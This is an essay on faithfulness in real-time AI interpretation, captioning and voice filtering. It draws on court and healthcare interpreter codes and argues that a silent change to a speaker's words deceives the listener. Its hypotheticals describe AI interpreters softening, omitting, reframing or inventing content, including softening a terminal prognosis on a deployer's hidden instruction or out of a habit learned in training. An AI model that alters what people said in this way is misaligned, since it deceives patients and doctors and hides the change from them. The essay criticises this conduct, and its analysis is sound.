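# Faithfulness in AI that interprets or filters speech, sound and images in real time

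## How AI comes between speaker and listener

AI systems now interpret conversations into another language, caption speech, change the sound of a voice and describe streets to people who cannot see them, all in real time. A person or system that relays speech, sound or images in this way is a mediator, and its fidelity, or faithfulness, is how closely it preserves what someone said and how they said it. Human interpreters have long had rules about fidelity. Software now does part of their work for a few cents a minute, and most of the people who depend on it cannot compare what they hear with the original.

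Suppose a doctor who speaks only English is treating a patient who speaks only Spanish, and an earbud interprets for him. He asks whether she is still taking her blood-pressure tablets. Her answer, translated as closely as possible, is "No. I stopped those damn pills two weeks ago because they made me faint, and your colleague ignored me when I told him." Her Spanish words and the angry voice in which she says them are the source. The English that the doctor hears is the rendering. She is the speaker and he is the listener until he replies, when they switch roles. The hospital, which chose and set up the interpreter, is the deployer. It may have its own interests in how the conversation goes, such as fewer complaints and shorter appointments.

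### Mediators in use in late 2026

The newest live speech translator is Google's Gemini 4 Live Translate, which Li and Crew (2026) announced on December 2 in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*. It covers more than 70 languages and runs in the Google Translate phone app, in smart glasses and, for paying subscribers, in Google Meet video calls, as McNeal (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*. Meet used to translate only five languages, and only to and from English, according to Google's announcement of the previous model, *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*.

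OpenAI sells a comparable model to developers, who build it into their own products. GPT-Realtime-Translate, released in May 2026, translates speech from more than 70 languages into only 13 and costs $0.034 a minute, according to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026). If the model can translate from a patient's language but not into it, she can make herself understood to the doctor but cannot hear his answer in her own language.

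Apple's AirPods play the translation in the wearer's ear while a paired iPhone does the processing and displays a transcript. Someone without AirPods reads the wearer's reply on the phone or hears it from the phone's speaker, according to Apple's *Translate in-person conversations with AirPods*. The feature supported nine languages when the British consumer organisation Which? tried it for *We tested Apple's Live Translation feature*. Timekettle's LiveTalk earbuds, reviewed in *The Timekettle LiveTalk earbuds can play audio, translate, and help you learn* (Cervantes, 2026), support 54.

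Reviewers differ on how well translation earbuds work. Egbon (2026), in *How do translation earbuds actually work?*, tells buyers to lower their expectations, while Jewiss (2026), in *I Tested AirPods' Live Translation In Japan*, found the translation imperfect but free of embarrassing mistakes. A reviewer who tests a device on a trip will notice errors that derail an exchange, such as a wrong dish or a wrong platform, but would not notice if the device made a complaint more polite.

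Live captions turn speech into text, usually in the same language. OpenAI offers GPT-Realtime-Whisper for meetings, classrooms and broadcasts. In July 2026 it added GPT-Live-Transcribe and GPT-Transcribe, which use context better and transcribe real-world audio more accurately, according to the Chinese news agency Cailianshe (财联社's *OpenAI在API中引入了两种新的转录模型* (2026)). Google has its own captioning models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), which summarises their properties and limits, lists hallucination among their possible faults. A deaf person who follows a meeting through captions gets the words the program recognised but very little information about the speaker's voice.

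Other mediators change or filter sound without translating it. Voice changers alter an accent or tone during a call. The American company Sanas sells accent conversion to call centres, and SoftBank's SoftVoice makes angry callers sound calmer to the staff who answer them. Selective hearing devices let some sounds through and suppress others. Noise-cancelling headphones do this crudely. Researchers at the University of Washington have built a prototype that lets the wearer look at one person for a few seconds and then hear mainly that person.

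Some AI tools describe scenes for blind people. The app Be My Eyes, which began by connecting them with sighted volunteers over video, has offered AI descriptions of photographs since 2023. The scene is a room or a street, and there may be no speaker in it. Any description leaves out most of what the camera captured, so choosing what to mention matters as much as describing it accurately.

### Where words, tone and identity get lost

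The older way to build a speech translator is a cascade, a chain of separate programs, each working on the output of the one before. The first, speech recognition, turns the patient's voice into Spanish text. In Latin American Spanish, *dos semanas* (two weeks) and *doce semanas* (twelve weeks) differ by one short syllable, so noise on the ward can lead to the wrong date. Recognition also removes nearly all of the tone, because the text is the same whether she shouted or sighed. Unless the program separates speakers, a remark from her daughter appears in the same line of text as her own words.

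A translation program then turns the Spanish text into English. It has only the transcript to work from, so if speech recognition produced "twelve weeks," the translation will say twelve weeks too. Register, the level of formality or coarseness, can shift. *Malditas* may become "damn" or disappear, and English has no equivalent of the polite Spanish "your" in "your colleague." The force of the answer, meaning what it does as distinct from its content, can also change, so that a complaint comes across as a passing remark. In *Bridging the Usability Gap*, Fantinuoli (2026), an interpreting scholar at the University of Mainz, gives the example of a business meeting in which a system gets the figures and names right but weakens the cues that show whether a decision is tentative or final.

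In the last step, a speech synthesiser reads the English aloud. Which? found that AirPods wearers hear the voice of Siri, Apple's assistant, over the person who is talking. The doctor can still hear that the patient is upset, but he cannot tell which words she said angrily. On a phone call that carried only the translated audio, he would not hear that she was upset.

Direct speech-to-speech models convert sound to sound without relying on intermediate text to carry the whole message. Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, the predecessor of Google's current model, receives audio in slices of a tenth of a second and speaks its translation while the speaker is still talking. Google claims that it preserves intonation, pacing and pitch. If it does, the listener can hear the patient's anger, though a pitch pattern that sounds furious in one language may sound merely lively in another.

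Direct models have their own faults, several of which concern who is speaking. Google's *Live translation with Gemini Live API*, a guide for developers, warns that the synthetic voice may shift after a long pause, take on the wrong gender because of how the speech began, or stick to one voice when several people talk in quick succession. If the daughter breaks in to say that her mother fell on the stairs, the doctor may hear it in the mother's voice. To keep latency (the delay between source and rendering) low, the model accepts no images, so it cannot detect which box of tablets the patient is pointing at. It also filters out noise and music, which helps in a café but might also remove a sob.

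Live translation can also drop words. One developer's forum report, *gemini-3.5-live-translate-preview consistently truncates the last words of translated audio output*, describes translated speech that breaks off early while the written version is often complete. This is a single report about a preview version, but it points to a difference between cascaded and direct designs. In a cascade, the program translates the transcript, so a bilingual auditor can find the step that failed by comparing the transcript with a recording. A direct model produces the transcript as a second output beside the audio. Google notes that trouble detecting the language should affect only the source transcript and leave the translation accurate, so the two can diverge.

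The choice of model also determines how much control a deployer has over the translation. Google's translation service accepts a target language and a few settings, but no written instructions. Conversational voice models do accept written instructions. One example is GPT-Live-1, which can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* advertises the model's stronger instruction following. A hospital that built its interpreter on such a model could add a one-line instruction to keep the conversation courteous, which neither the doctor nor the patient would see.

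### How a rendering can depart from its source

The patient's answer can change in several ways, through a fault or by someone's choice. The table lists four, with what the doctor would hear and what he might do next.

| Departure | Rendering in the doctor's ear | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| **Softening:** making the rendering milder, politer or calmer than the source | "No, I stopped the pills two weeks ago because they made me faint, and I'm not sure your colleague had time to listen." | He does not realise that she is making a complaint. |
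| **Omission:** leaving out something that the source contained | "No. I stopped those damn pills two weeks ago, and your colleague ignored me." | He prescribes the same tablets again. |
| **Reframing:** keeping the event or claim but changing the name, viewpoint or emphasis under which it appears | "No. I have failed to follow my treatment for two weeks because the pills made me faint, and your colleague ignored me when I told him." | He notes that she is unreliable with medication. |
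| **Invention:** adding content that has no basis in the source | "No. I stopped those damn pills two weeks ago because they made me faint and gave me a rash, and your colleague ignored me when I told him." | He records a drug allergy that she does not have. |

Machine learning researchers usually call invention "hallucination". Omission differs from condensation, which conveys the same thing in fewer words without losing anything that matters for the listener's purpose. If the patient had said "two weeks, yes, two weeks now", an interpreter could say "two weeks" once without leaving out anything the doctor needed.

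A filter is a mediator meant to change what its user perceives. The hospital might switch on a setting that gives every patient an even, pleasant voice. The doctor would then hear all of the patient's words, including "damn", but not the anger. An interpreter that flattened the patient's voice by accident could produce the same sound. The setting is a filter because someone asked for the change, in this case the hospital rather than the patient or the doctor.

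It also matters whether the listener learns of a change. A change is marked if the listener gets a signal, such as a note on the phone that the patient sounded angry, and silent otherwise. Every rendering in the table is silent, and each is fluent English that a patient might well have said.

### Why the listener cannot check

Live interpreting allows none of the checks that written translation does. A translator can reread a document, look up a term and hand the draft to a reviser, and a reader who doubts a passage can later compare it with the original. Fantinuoli defines machine interpreting partly by the lack of any chance to edit or revise. Human interpreters work under the same constraint. In *Toward Machine Interpreting*, Apple researchers Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues (2025) observe that immediacy makes interpreting useful but also limits the chance to correct mistakes.

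Simultaneous systems face a further difficulty because they start speaking before the sentence is over. A German patient who says *Ich nehme die Tabletten nicht* reveals only with the last word that she is not taking the tablets. Waiting for that word adds delay, and the pressure to keep up can force omissions. In Google's own test of Gemini 4 Live Translate, the first sound came after 1.83 seconds, but the average word trailed its source by 4.81 seconds, according to GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026).

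The listener acts on what he hears, so within a minute of an interpreting error a doctor may have based his next question or a prescription on it. A mistake in a translated leaflet can be corrected later, but a mistake in live interpreting has already shaped the rest of the appointment by the time anybody could notice it.

Usually nobody in the room can notice a mistranslation. Apple warns in a footnote to *Use Live Translation with your AirPods* that the output may be inaccurate, unexpected or offensive, and advises users to check important information. The advice is sound, but the doctor has little to check against. The English transcript on his phone shows the same translation he heard, so it can help if he misheard the earbud but not if the system mistranslated the patient. Which? found that the app does not save conversations, so he can't review the transcript later with a bilingual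 colleague.

His best option is to repeat the answer back: "You stopped two weeks ago because you fainted?" If the system had changed two weeks to twelve, the patient would probably catch the error, provided that his question reached her accurately. But she would not notice if the system had softened what she said, because his question repeats only the facts and doesn't show whether he heard her anger.

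Developers are better placed than listeners to judge a translation, because they have both the original speech and the translated version. Google used an automated evaluation of translation errors to score Gemini 4 Live Translate on 1,500 speech segments in 12 language pairs. The new model scored 0.64 out of 1, and its predecessor scored 0.54. GeekRadar rightly cautions against reading these scores as the share of words translated correctly. Such scores can help a hospital choose between products, but the doctor can't use them to judge whether the sentence he has just heard was translated badly.

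An always-on system is also easy to forget. When a human interpreter is in the room, both sides can see that a third person is choosing the words. AirPods start translating after one press on the stems and then keep going on their own, and Google advertises its translator as speaking fluidly, without awkward pauses, and mirroring the speaker's tone. How quickly users stop noticing the system is an empirical question, but the more smoothly it works, the easier it becomes to mistake its translation for the speaker's own words.

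The usual forms of disclosure do little to solve this problem. OpenAI requires developers to make clear to users that they are interacting with AI, unless the context makes it obvious. Google embeds an imperceptible watermark called SynthID in the audio its models generate, so that it can be detected as AI-made. The doctor could know that a machine produced the voice in his ear and still have no sign that it had changed the patient's words.

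## What human interpreters are bound to do

In the United States, the most exacting rules on fidelity apply to court interpreters. Hewitt's *Model Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in the Judiciary* offers rules for state courts to copy, written with advice from judges, lawyers, court administrators and working interpreters. Its first canon requires interpreters to give a complete and accurate version of what people say, "without altering, omitting, or adding anything", and forbids them to insert their own explanations.

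One of the canon's two stated purposes is to make the English proceedings reflect precisely what the witness said. Suppose the patient who stopped taking her tablets sues the hospital and testifies in Spanish. The court reporter normally takes down only the English, so the interpreter's words become her testimony, both for the jury and for any appeals court. If the interpreter leaves out her statement that the pills made her faint, the record won't include it.

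The other purpose is to put her on an equal footing with people who understand English, so the interpreter may not leave words out or give her extra help. According to the Nevada Judiciary's *Code of Professional Responsibility Commentary*, which repeats much of Hewitt's text, she should understand as much as an English speaker of the same education and intelligence would. If the hospital's lawyer asks her a convoluted question, the interpreter must make the Spanish equally convoluted and leave any objection to her own lawyer.

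The interpreter must render every statement, including obscene, rambling, incoherent and evasive ones, and must repeat apparent mistakes. If a witness gives a date that cannot be right, the jury needs to hear that date, because the mistake may affect whether they believe her. This does not require translating word for word, and Hewitt rejects literal versions that distort the meaning.

### How the court codes differ

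The federal courts' standards for contract interpreters, reproduced in the *Code of Ethics* of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, are a little stricter on style. An interpretation must preserve the level of language, so "those damn pills" cannot become "the medication". The standards also require interpreters to correct any error they discover during the proceeding. Hewitt and Nevada include the same duty, but in the commentary beneath the canon.

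Nevada defines interpretation as conserving the meaning, tone, style and register of the original, but its commentary allows the interpreter to convey emotion slightly less strongly. An interpreter should not weep when a witness weeps, because this might look like mockery and because the judge and jury can see the witness's emotions for themselves. The second reason depends on everyone being in the same room. A doctor on a phone call that carries only translated audio can't see the patient's face, so if the system toned down the patient's voice to the same degree, the doctor would miss emotion that a jury could still see.

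The Iowa Judicial Branch's *Code of Professional Conduct for Court Interpreters and Translators* (2017) requires the "closest natural equivalent" of the source and prohibits changing the meaning of what someone said. This standard is realistic, since an interpreter always chooses among possible equivalents. Iowa interpreters should also keep the speaker's ambiguities, which can be hard. The Spanish *su informe*, for example, can mean his, her, your or their report, and the interpreter has to choose one in English. When a phrase has no direct equivalent, the interpreter asks the judge for permission to explain the problem and then offers the most accurate version available.

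### Healthcare, conference and sign language interpreting

Healthcare interpreters start with much the same aim. The accuracy rule in the *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005) is meant to let each party know precisely what the others have said. These standards come from the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC), an American professional body. The NCIHC's *A National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care* (2004) calls for interpreters to convey the "content and spirit" of the message, taking its cultural context into account. The *Medical Interpreting Standards of Practice*, also American, makes "cultural interface" one of an interpreter's three main areas of work.

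NCIHC has now drafted a revised code, and its guidance clarifies what attention to culture involves. According to NCIHC's *Prompts and Examples*, interpreters convey everything, including rude remarks, pleasantries and asides, and keep the speaker's level of politeness. They may also alert the doctor and patient to a cultural difference that seems to be causing a misunderstanding. For example, some patients avoid saying "no" directly, so a doctor may mistake a vague reply for consent. The interpreter can raise that possibility and invite the patient to explain. To avoid stereotyping, interpreters should check their assumptions about someone's culture with that person before acting on them.

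A court interpreter who noticed the same vague reply would translate it just as vaguely and say nothing more. Courts and hospitals also differ in what they expect when a listener can't follow. In Iowa, a court interpreter keeps the speaker's level of language even if the listener does not fully understand it. The US health department's Office for Civil Rights, however, expects a hospital interpreter to convey a treatment option so that the patient fully understands the consequences of accepting or refusing it. The difference makes sense because each side's lawyers in a trial can clear up or exploit a confusing answer, whereas a doctor and patient usually want the same thing and both lose from a misunderstanding.

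Conference interpreters have little chance to explain anything, because they usually work from a booth while the speaker keeps talking. The code of their international association, AIIC, has traditionally focused on secrecy and on refusing work they are not qualified for. The Registry of Interpreters for the Deaf and the National Association of the Deaf adopted a code of conduct for sign language interpreters in the United States in 2005. Like the healthcare codes, it emphasizes conveying the content and spirit of what is said, in language that the people in the conversation readily understand.

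Sign languages also complicate the rule about emotion, because facial expressions and body movements are part of the language. An interpreter who kept a straight face would leave things out. Under Hewitt's code, spoken-language interpreters should not mimic a witness's emotions, but sign language interpreters must use every visual cue the language needs and make sure the court does not mistake this for misconduct.

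### Speaking as "I" and stepping out of role

Interpreters normally speak in the first person, as if they were the speaker. When a patient says she has stopped taking her tablets, the interpreter says "I stopped," not "She says she stopped." NCIHC's draft guidance recommends this "whenever possible and effective", to keep the doctor and patient talking to each other and not to the interpreter. In court, using the first person also makes the English record read as the witness's own answers.

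Interpreters use "I" for the speaker, so they usually call themselves "the interpreter". NCIHC suggests that a correction begin with "The interpreter made a mistake" and then give a better version of what the speaker meant. Hewitt also expects interpreters to make it clear when they are speaking for themselves. A translation earbud will use "I" for the speaker by default, but it may have no recognisable way to mark its own messages. A doctor who hears "Sorry, I didn't catch that" then can't tell whether the words came from the patient or the software.

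Court interpreters may step out of role to ask a speaker to repeat something or slow down, ask for help with a word they don't understand, correct their own errors, or report that they can't do the job competently. In Iowa, when two interpreters work as a team, the one who is not speaking listens for errors. If she thinks she has heard one, she asks the judge for permission to discuss it with her colleague, who then corrects the record if necessary.

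Healthcare interpreters can intervene for more reasons, such as to clear up a cultural misunderstanding or add a useful fact that nobody else has mentioned, but they must do so openly. An interpreter who has a side conversation with the patient must tell the doctor what they discussed.

The codes also make exceptions for danger. Hewitt says a court interpreter who learns of imminent harm to someone should inform a judicial authority who is not involved in the case. Nevada has a similar rule and leaves the next step to a judge. In Iowa, the threat must be of death or bodily harm, and the interpreter must be reasonably certain that disclosure is necessary. If the person is a party with a lawyer, the interpreter tells the lawyer. Under NCIHC's draft, an interpreter who learns that a patient plans to hurt themselves or someone else first encourages the patient to tell the doctor, and tells the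 doctor directly if the patient refuses.

NCIHC would also let an interpreter argue on someone's behalf during an appointment, which it calls advocacy. The interpreter could do this only if there is objective evidence of serious, imminent and avoidable harm, and the person who could prevent it has heard about the problem and failed to act.

These are all exceptions to confidentiality or neutrality, and none allows the interpreter to change the message. In one NCIHC scenario, a surgeon is severely rude to a patient. The interpreter conveys the surgeon's tone, then asks whether the patient is distressed and would like the interpreter to request more politeness. A softened translation might spare the patient's feelings, but it would hide the surgeon's rudeness and take away the patient's choice of whether to object.

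### Two legal definitions of fidelity

Two US regulations require fidelity. One covers telephone relay services, which connect people who are deaf or have speech disabilities with people using an ordinary phone. In the older text-based service, an operator called a communications assistant reads the user's typed words aloud and types the reply. Under 47 CFR 64.604, as of June 4, 2026, communications assistants may not intentionally alter a conversation and must relay all of it verbatim, unless the user specifically requests a summary or asks for interpretation of a call in American Sign Language.

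The requirement to relay calls verbatim is stricter than anything in the court codes. It is workable because both sides of a typed call are usually in English. The rule makes an exception for ASL because nobody can relay one language verbatim in another. Only the relay user, not the company running the service, may authorise a shorter version.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates these services, evidently wrote this regulation for human assistants. It requires them to type at least 60 words a minute and tells providers to try to meet requests for an assistant of a particular gender. But according to the FCC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the commission has certified captioning services that use only speech recognition since 2020, and in late 2024 it certified two fully automated text relay services. Providers seeking certification must explain how they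 will meet each minimum standard that applies to them, which gives the FCC a way to hold a company to a duty that the regulation places on an assistant.

The FCC reports that automatic captions are often at least as accurate as human ones. Even so, a coalition of disability advocates and researchers called for objective measures of automated relay's performance. In January 2026 the FCC invited comments on such measures and on whether every text relay service should have to offer human assistance.

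The other regulation, which applies to healthcare providers that receive federal funding, defines a qualified interpreter for a patient with limited English. Under the eCFR's *§ 92.4 Definitions*, as of June 15, 2026, the interpreter must have demonstrated proficiency in both languages, follow generally accepted interpreter ethics, and interpret effectively, accurately and impartially "without changes, omissions, or additions". The interpreter must also preserve the "tone, sentiment, and emotional level" of the original. The regulation does not include Nevada's allowance for slightly weaker emotion.

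Under the eCFR's *§ 92.201 Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a provider must offer a qualified interpreter whenever the regulations require interpreting, although the patient may decline. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association concludes in *Collaborating With Interpreters, Transliterators, and Translators* that apps do not meet the definition of a qualified interpreter. On that reading, a hospital that gave its doctor a translation earbud and offered the patient nothing else would break the rule, however well the earbud worked.

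A hospital may use machine translation for text, but a qualified human translator must review the result if accuracy is essential or the text is critical to the patient's rights or access to care. There is no time for such a review when interpreting live speech.

### Neutral channel or participant

In *Interpreting as Interaction* (1998), the Swedish interpreting scholar Cecilia Wadensjö drew on recordings of interpreted conversations to argue that interpreters coordinate the talk as well as relay it, for example by influencing who speaks next and deciding when to ask for clarification. Her account challenged the idea, suggested by a ban on additions and explanations, that an interpreter is a neutral channel for other people's words. Claudia Angelelli, who studied interpreters at a Californian hospital for *Medical Interpreting and Cross-Cultural Communication* (2004), also described them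 as active and visible participants.

The best argument for the participant view is that interpreters can't be strictly neutral. When two people talk at once, the interpreter has to choose whom to translate first. When a word has several possible equivalents, she has to pick one. Interpreters also vary in how politely they put things. A code of conduct that treats them as conduits doesn't help them make these choices well, and it encourages everyone else to forget that they are making them.

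NCIHC has moved some way towards this position. Its *Introduction to the Revised Code* describes interpreting as a "practice profession" like nursing or teaching, whose members face situations too varied for rigid rules and should consider the results of their actions. Some users also want more from an interpreter than accurate sentences. *Sign Language Interpreting Leaders Chart a Path for Ethical AI*, from the Advisory Group on AI and Sign Language Interpreting, reports a survey of people who use ASL interpreters. The social side of interpreting and the quality of the technology had nearly equal weight in the survey's findings.

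The first argument for the neutral channel is that listeners usually cannot check what they hear. An interpreter who adjusts the message to get a good outcome must first decide which outcome is good. A patient who wants to complain and a hospital that wants a short, calm appointment will disagree about that, and neither will know that the interpreter has chosen between them. A flat ban on changes is also easier to apply in the second or two an interpreter has to think, and easier to enforce afterwards from a recording. Interpreters will sometimes fall short of this standard, as people do with most professional standards, but that alone is a poor reason to lower it.

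The two sides disagree less about silent changes than they seem to. NCIHC's draft tells interpreters not to manipulate a message to steer someone's decision, and NCIHC's *Core Values* warns them against leaving things out because they find the content offensive or uncomfortable. The participant view mostly adds permission to act openly. The two sides still disagree about how often interpreters should do so, and about how much they are to blame if they translate accurately but say nothing more when they see a misunderstanding causing harm.

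Like human interpreters, AI systems must make some unavoidable choices, such as deciding when a speaker has finished and which of two voices to translate. That is a reason to examine how they make those choices, but a weak reason to give them the discretion that NCIHC gives human interpreters. In the draft code, discretion comes with training, reflection on past cases and debriefing with clinicians. A hospital that buys an interpreting app has no comparable grounds for trusting the app's judgement about what would be good for a patient.

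### Which duties a machine could take on

Many of an interpreter's duties concern the interpretation itself or how she delivers it, and software could in principle meet these. Other duties depend on her being able to make a promise and suffer for breaking it.

| Duty of a human interpreter | What it would take for a machine |
|---|---|
| Leave nothing out, add nothing, and keep the register and tone | Renderings that hold up when an auditor compares them with the source |
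| Correct errors discovered later | A system that rechecks earlier output as the conversation supplies more context |
| Make clear when she is speaking for herself | A separate voice, sound or label for the system's own messages |
| Report that she can't interpret competently | A reliable estimate of its own uncertainty |
| Keep what she hears confidential | Limits on what the developer and deployer store and who can see it |
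| Disclose conflicts of interest | Disclosure by the organisations behind the system |
| Take an oath, answer challenges and accept discipline | A person or organisation that does so in its place |

Confidentiality makes interpreting harder to audit. The telephone relay rule generally forbids providers from keeping records of a conversation after the call ends. This protects callers, but it also removes the evidence needed to prove that a rendering was unfaithful. Audits of an automated service could instead use test calls or recordings from people who have agreed to take part.

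Conflicts of interest also take a different form for AI. A court interpreter must disclose that she is a defendant's cousin or has worked for the police on the case. An AI interpreter's conflicts can come from whoever pays for it or configures it. NCIHC gives the example of interpreters hired by a workers' compensation insurer, who tell everyone in the room who employs them. The equivalent for an AI interpreter would be to tell the patient that the hospital set it up, and whether the hospital gave it any instructions about how to translate.

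A human interpreter also has a duty to resist instructions that conflict with her professional obligations. If a court clerk told her to keep a witness's language courteous, Hewitt's code would require her to explain that her obligations forbid it and, if the clerk insisted, to take the matter to a supervisor or judge. The federal standards also require interpreters to report attempts to stop them complying with those standards. A hospital can put the same instruction into the hidden settings of a conversational AI model. The software could refuse the instruction and display a warning, but only if its developer had built it to do so and the hospital could not switch that behaviour off.

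The oath and the threat of discipline are harder to replace. Federal court interpreters become officers of the court when they take the oath. Nevada can remove an interpreter from its list for breaking the code, and the IMIA, an association of medical interpreters, can expel a member. A language model has no licence or livelihood to lose. An interpreter can also explain why she chose a word if someone challenges her work. A model can produce an explanation too, but that explanation may not describe what determined the output.

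People therefore have to be accountable for what an automated interpreter does. The relay regulation already requires a form of this accountability. When a relay provider claims payment from the public fund, a senior executive must swear under penalty of perjury that the company handled the calls in compliance with the FCC's rules. An executive can't vouch for every sentence, but the risk of prosecution is a reason to find out how the system behaves. Finding out would matter more for AI than for human staff, because a fault in one model can affect every conversation it interprets.

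### What the profession asks of AI

Interpreters have begun to set their own conditions for the use of AI. The Interpreting SAFE-AI Task Force, formed in 2023, brings together interpreters' associations, certifying bodies, language companies, technology vendors and researchers, according to Translatio's *ATA and others advocating for fair and ethical AI in interpreting* (2024). Its June 2024 guidance emphasises the user's autonomy, safety and wellbeing, transparent operation, human oversight, and privacy and security (SAFE-AI Task Force, 2024). These principles are mostly about when to use AI and who supervises it, and none is a rule of fidelity like the court canon.

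The SAFE-AI Task Force's slides *Interpreting with Integrity* (October 2024) turn the guidance into a procedure. An organisation first asks whether a conversation is low-risk. If it isn't, a human should interpret. If it is low-risk and simple, such as rescheduling an appointment, AI may interpret. If it is low-risk but complex, AI may interpret under human oversight, provided it can handle the content. The doctor's question about blood-pressure tablets would require a human interpreter, since a wrong answer could lead to a dangerous prescription.

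The task force drew partly on a survey of 2,543 people, most of them in the United States. More than 90% did not trust interpreting apps, and only 8% agreed that a machine interpreter was better than none. These figures are weak evidence about present systems because the survey measured opinion rather than performance and began in November 2023, more than two years before the live speech models now on sale. The respondents also included interpreting providers, who could lose work to automation. Among 243 people who use interpreting services, 54% thought automated interpreting mostly or totally suitable for low-risk conversations, but only 16% thought so for high-risk ones.

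Other interpreters' bodies have concentrated on disclosure. The Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators says in a position statement (AUSIT, 2025) that providers who use AI tools must tell their clients or end users, so that people can decide whether they would prefer a human. The patient with the blood-pressure tablets has to make that choice before the appointment starts, because once the earbud is translating, she has no way of knowing what a human interpreter would have told the doctor differently.

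## When an unfaithful rendering is dishonest

An interpreter who relays a lie does not lie herself. Suppose a patient tells her doctor in Spanish that she has never smoked. The interpreter saw her smoking outside the hospital ten minutes earlier, but says in English, "I have never smoked." The interpreter has done her job by relaying the patient's lie. This suggests that interpreters assert nothing of their own, which makes it hard to see how they could be dishonest.

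Yet the interpreter could deceive the doctor by changing the patient's false answer to a true one. If the interpreter said "I still smoke now and then," the doctor would be right about the patient's habits but wrong about what she had told him. He would think her candid, and might trust her next answer more than he should. The honesty of a rendering depends on whether it matches what the speaker said.

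### Who stands behind the words

The sociologist Erving Goffman's essay "Footing" (1979) divides the idea of a speaker into three roles. The animator produces the sounds. The author chooses the words and the sentiments they express. The principal is the person whose position the words state and who is committed to them. In ordinary conversation one person fills all three roles, but when a press secretary reads out a president's statement, the secretary is the animator, a speechwriter may be the author, and the president is the principal.

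When an interpreter says "I have never smoked," the patient is the principal and the interpreter is the animator. They share authorship, because the patient decided what to say and the interpreter chose the English words. With an AI interpreter, a speech synthesiser produces the sounds and a model chooses the words. The developer that trained the model influences those choices, as do any instructions from the deployer. If a hospital has told the model to keep conversations courteous, the hospital becomes part-author of every patient's complaint. The patient is still the principal, so the doctor will hold her to words that the hospital helped to write.

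Goffman's roles also help with the puzzle about lying. Interpreters speak as "I" on the speaker's behalf, so a false statement about smoking commits the patient, not the interpreter. But by offering her words as an interpretation, the interpreter implicitly claims that they are as close as she can get in English to what the patient said. The doctor relies on that claim when he writes "patient denies smoking" in his notes. An interpreter who had altered the answer couldn't defend herself by saying she was only speaking as somebody else.

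A writer who uses quotation marks makes a similar claim. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a psychoanalyst sued for defamation over quotations he said a journalist had fabricated. The US Supreme Court held that deliberately altering a speaker's words does not amount to knowing falsehood unless it materially changes the meaning. The court also recognised that a false quotation can harm someone through its wording as well as the facts it states. Defamation law doesn't govern interpreters, but the idea of a material change is useful for them too, because no English rendering can keep the Spanish words.

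### The argument from deception

The unspoken claim makes it possible to say when a silent change is dishonest. The argument runs as follows:

1. The listener takes the rendering as a report of what the speaker said.
2. A silent change gives the listener a false belief about what the speaker said.
3. The mediator, or whoever designed or configured it, brings this about knowingly.
4. The people affected have not agreed to the change.
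5. Such a change therefore deceives them.

The last step relies on an ordinary understanding of deception as knowingly giving people a false belief without their agreement. Such a change may still be justified, as people sometimes think deceptions are, but anyone who makes it needs to give a justification and can't avoid doing so by calling the change translation.

Suppose a doctor tells a Spanish-speaking patient, "You are dying." The AI interpreter has been set up to deliver bad news gently, so she hears *Usted está gravemente enferma*, "You are seriously ill." That is true, since a dying person is seriously ill. But she now believes the doctor told her she has a serious illness, which people can recover from. She asks when she can go back to work, and she puts off calling her brother in Mexico.

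The change also deceives the doctor. He believes he has told the patient that she is dying, so he may mistake her question about work for denial. If he writes in her notes that she knows her prognosis, his colleagues will believe it too and may not tell her themselves.

### Adaptation and gist

A translator might object to the second premise, because adaptation is part of translating. If the doctor says "You're out of the woods," a word-for-word Spanish version would confuse the patient. *Está fuera de peligro* ("You are out of danger") replaces the metaphor and tells her what he meant. Some changes are also unavoidable, such as choosing between a familiar and a polite "you" in Spanish.

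This objection shows that the second premise is too broad. It should cover only changes that would lead a reasonable listener to a materially different conclusion about what the speaker said. One way to apply this test is to imagine that the speaker understands both languages. The doctor would accept "You are out of danger" as what he had said, but not "You are seriously ill." Some cases will be borderline, especially those involving politeness, where a literal version can also mislead. The dying patient's case isn't borderline, because Spanish has a plain equivalent, *Se está muriendo*, so the system had no linguistic reason to use a milder phrase.

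Another objection, to the first premise, is that many listeners want only the gist. A tourist asking the price of a bowl doesn't care about the stallholder's exact words. But a gist is still a report of what was said, just a less detailed one, and the tourist would feel misled if the system changed the price. In the hospital, "You are seriously ill" doesn't even give the gist, because the doctor's whole point was the prognosis.

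The first premise fails for some listeners. Someone who watches a film with a comic voice-over doesn't take the jokes for the actors' lines. A very wary user might treat everything from an interpreting earbud as a guess, which would make her harder to deceive but would also give her little reason to use it in a hospital. Most people who rely on an interpreter have to take its words as a report, because otherwise they couldn't take part in the conversation.

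### A model without intentions

One objection to the third premise is that a language model has no intentions, so it can't deceive anybody. Whether models have anything like intentions is disputed, but the argument often doesn't depend on the answer, because the people who build and configure these systems do have intentions. A hospital administrator who writes "deliver bad news gently" into the settings knows that patients will hear something milder than the doctor's words. She may not know which patients, just as someone who waters down a hospital's medicine supply doesn't know who will get the weak doses.

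The developer's position is less clear if nobody gave such an instruction. A model could learn in training to soften bad news, for instance because its raters preferred pleasant answers. If the developer discovered this habit in testing and sold the model for hospital use without a warning, it would know that patients would form false beliefs. It could be deceiving them even if it regretted this, since the third premise requires knowledge, not a wish to mislead.

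Some researchers would also drop the requirement of knowledge. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A model that softens prognoses because training rewarded pleasant answers would fit this definition, whether or not anybody had noticed. The definition is useful to an auditor, who can observe a pattern of false beliefs but not a state of mind. It is less useful for deciding whom to blame. If neither the developer nor the deployer knew that the model softened prognoses, the patient has suffered the same loss, but they should be accused of carelessness, if they should have known, rather than dishonesty.

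If deception requires knowledge, a company could stay innocent of it by never testing how its model handles bad news. But people who avoid finding something out because they suspect the answer are hardly more honest than people who know it. A developer that received complaints that its model softened diagnoses and declined to investigate should count as knowing.

### Known products and kind motives

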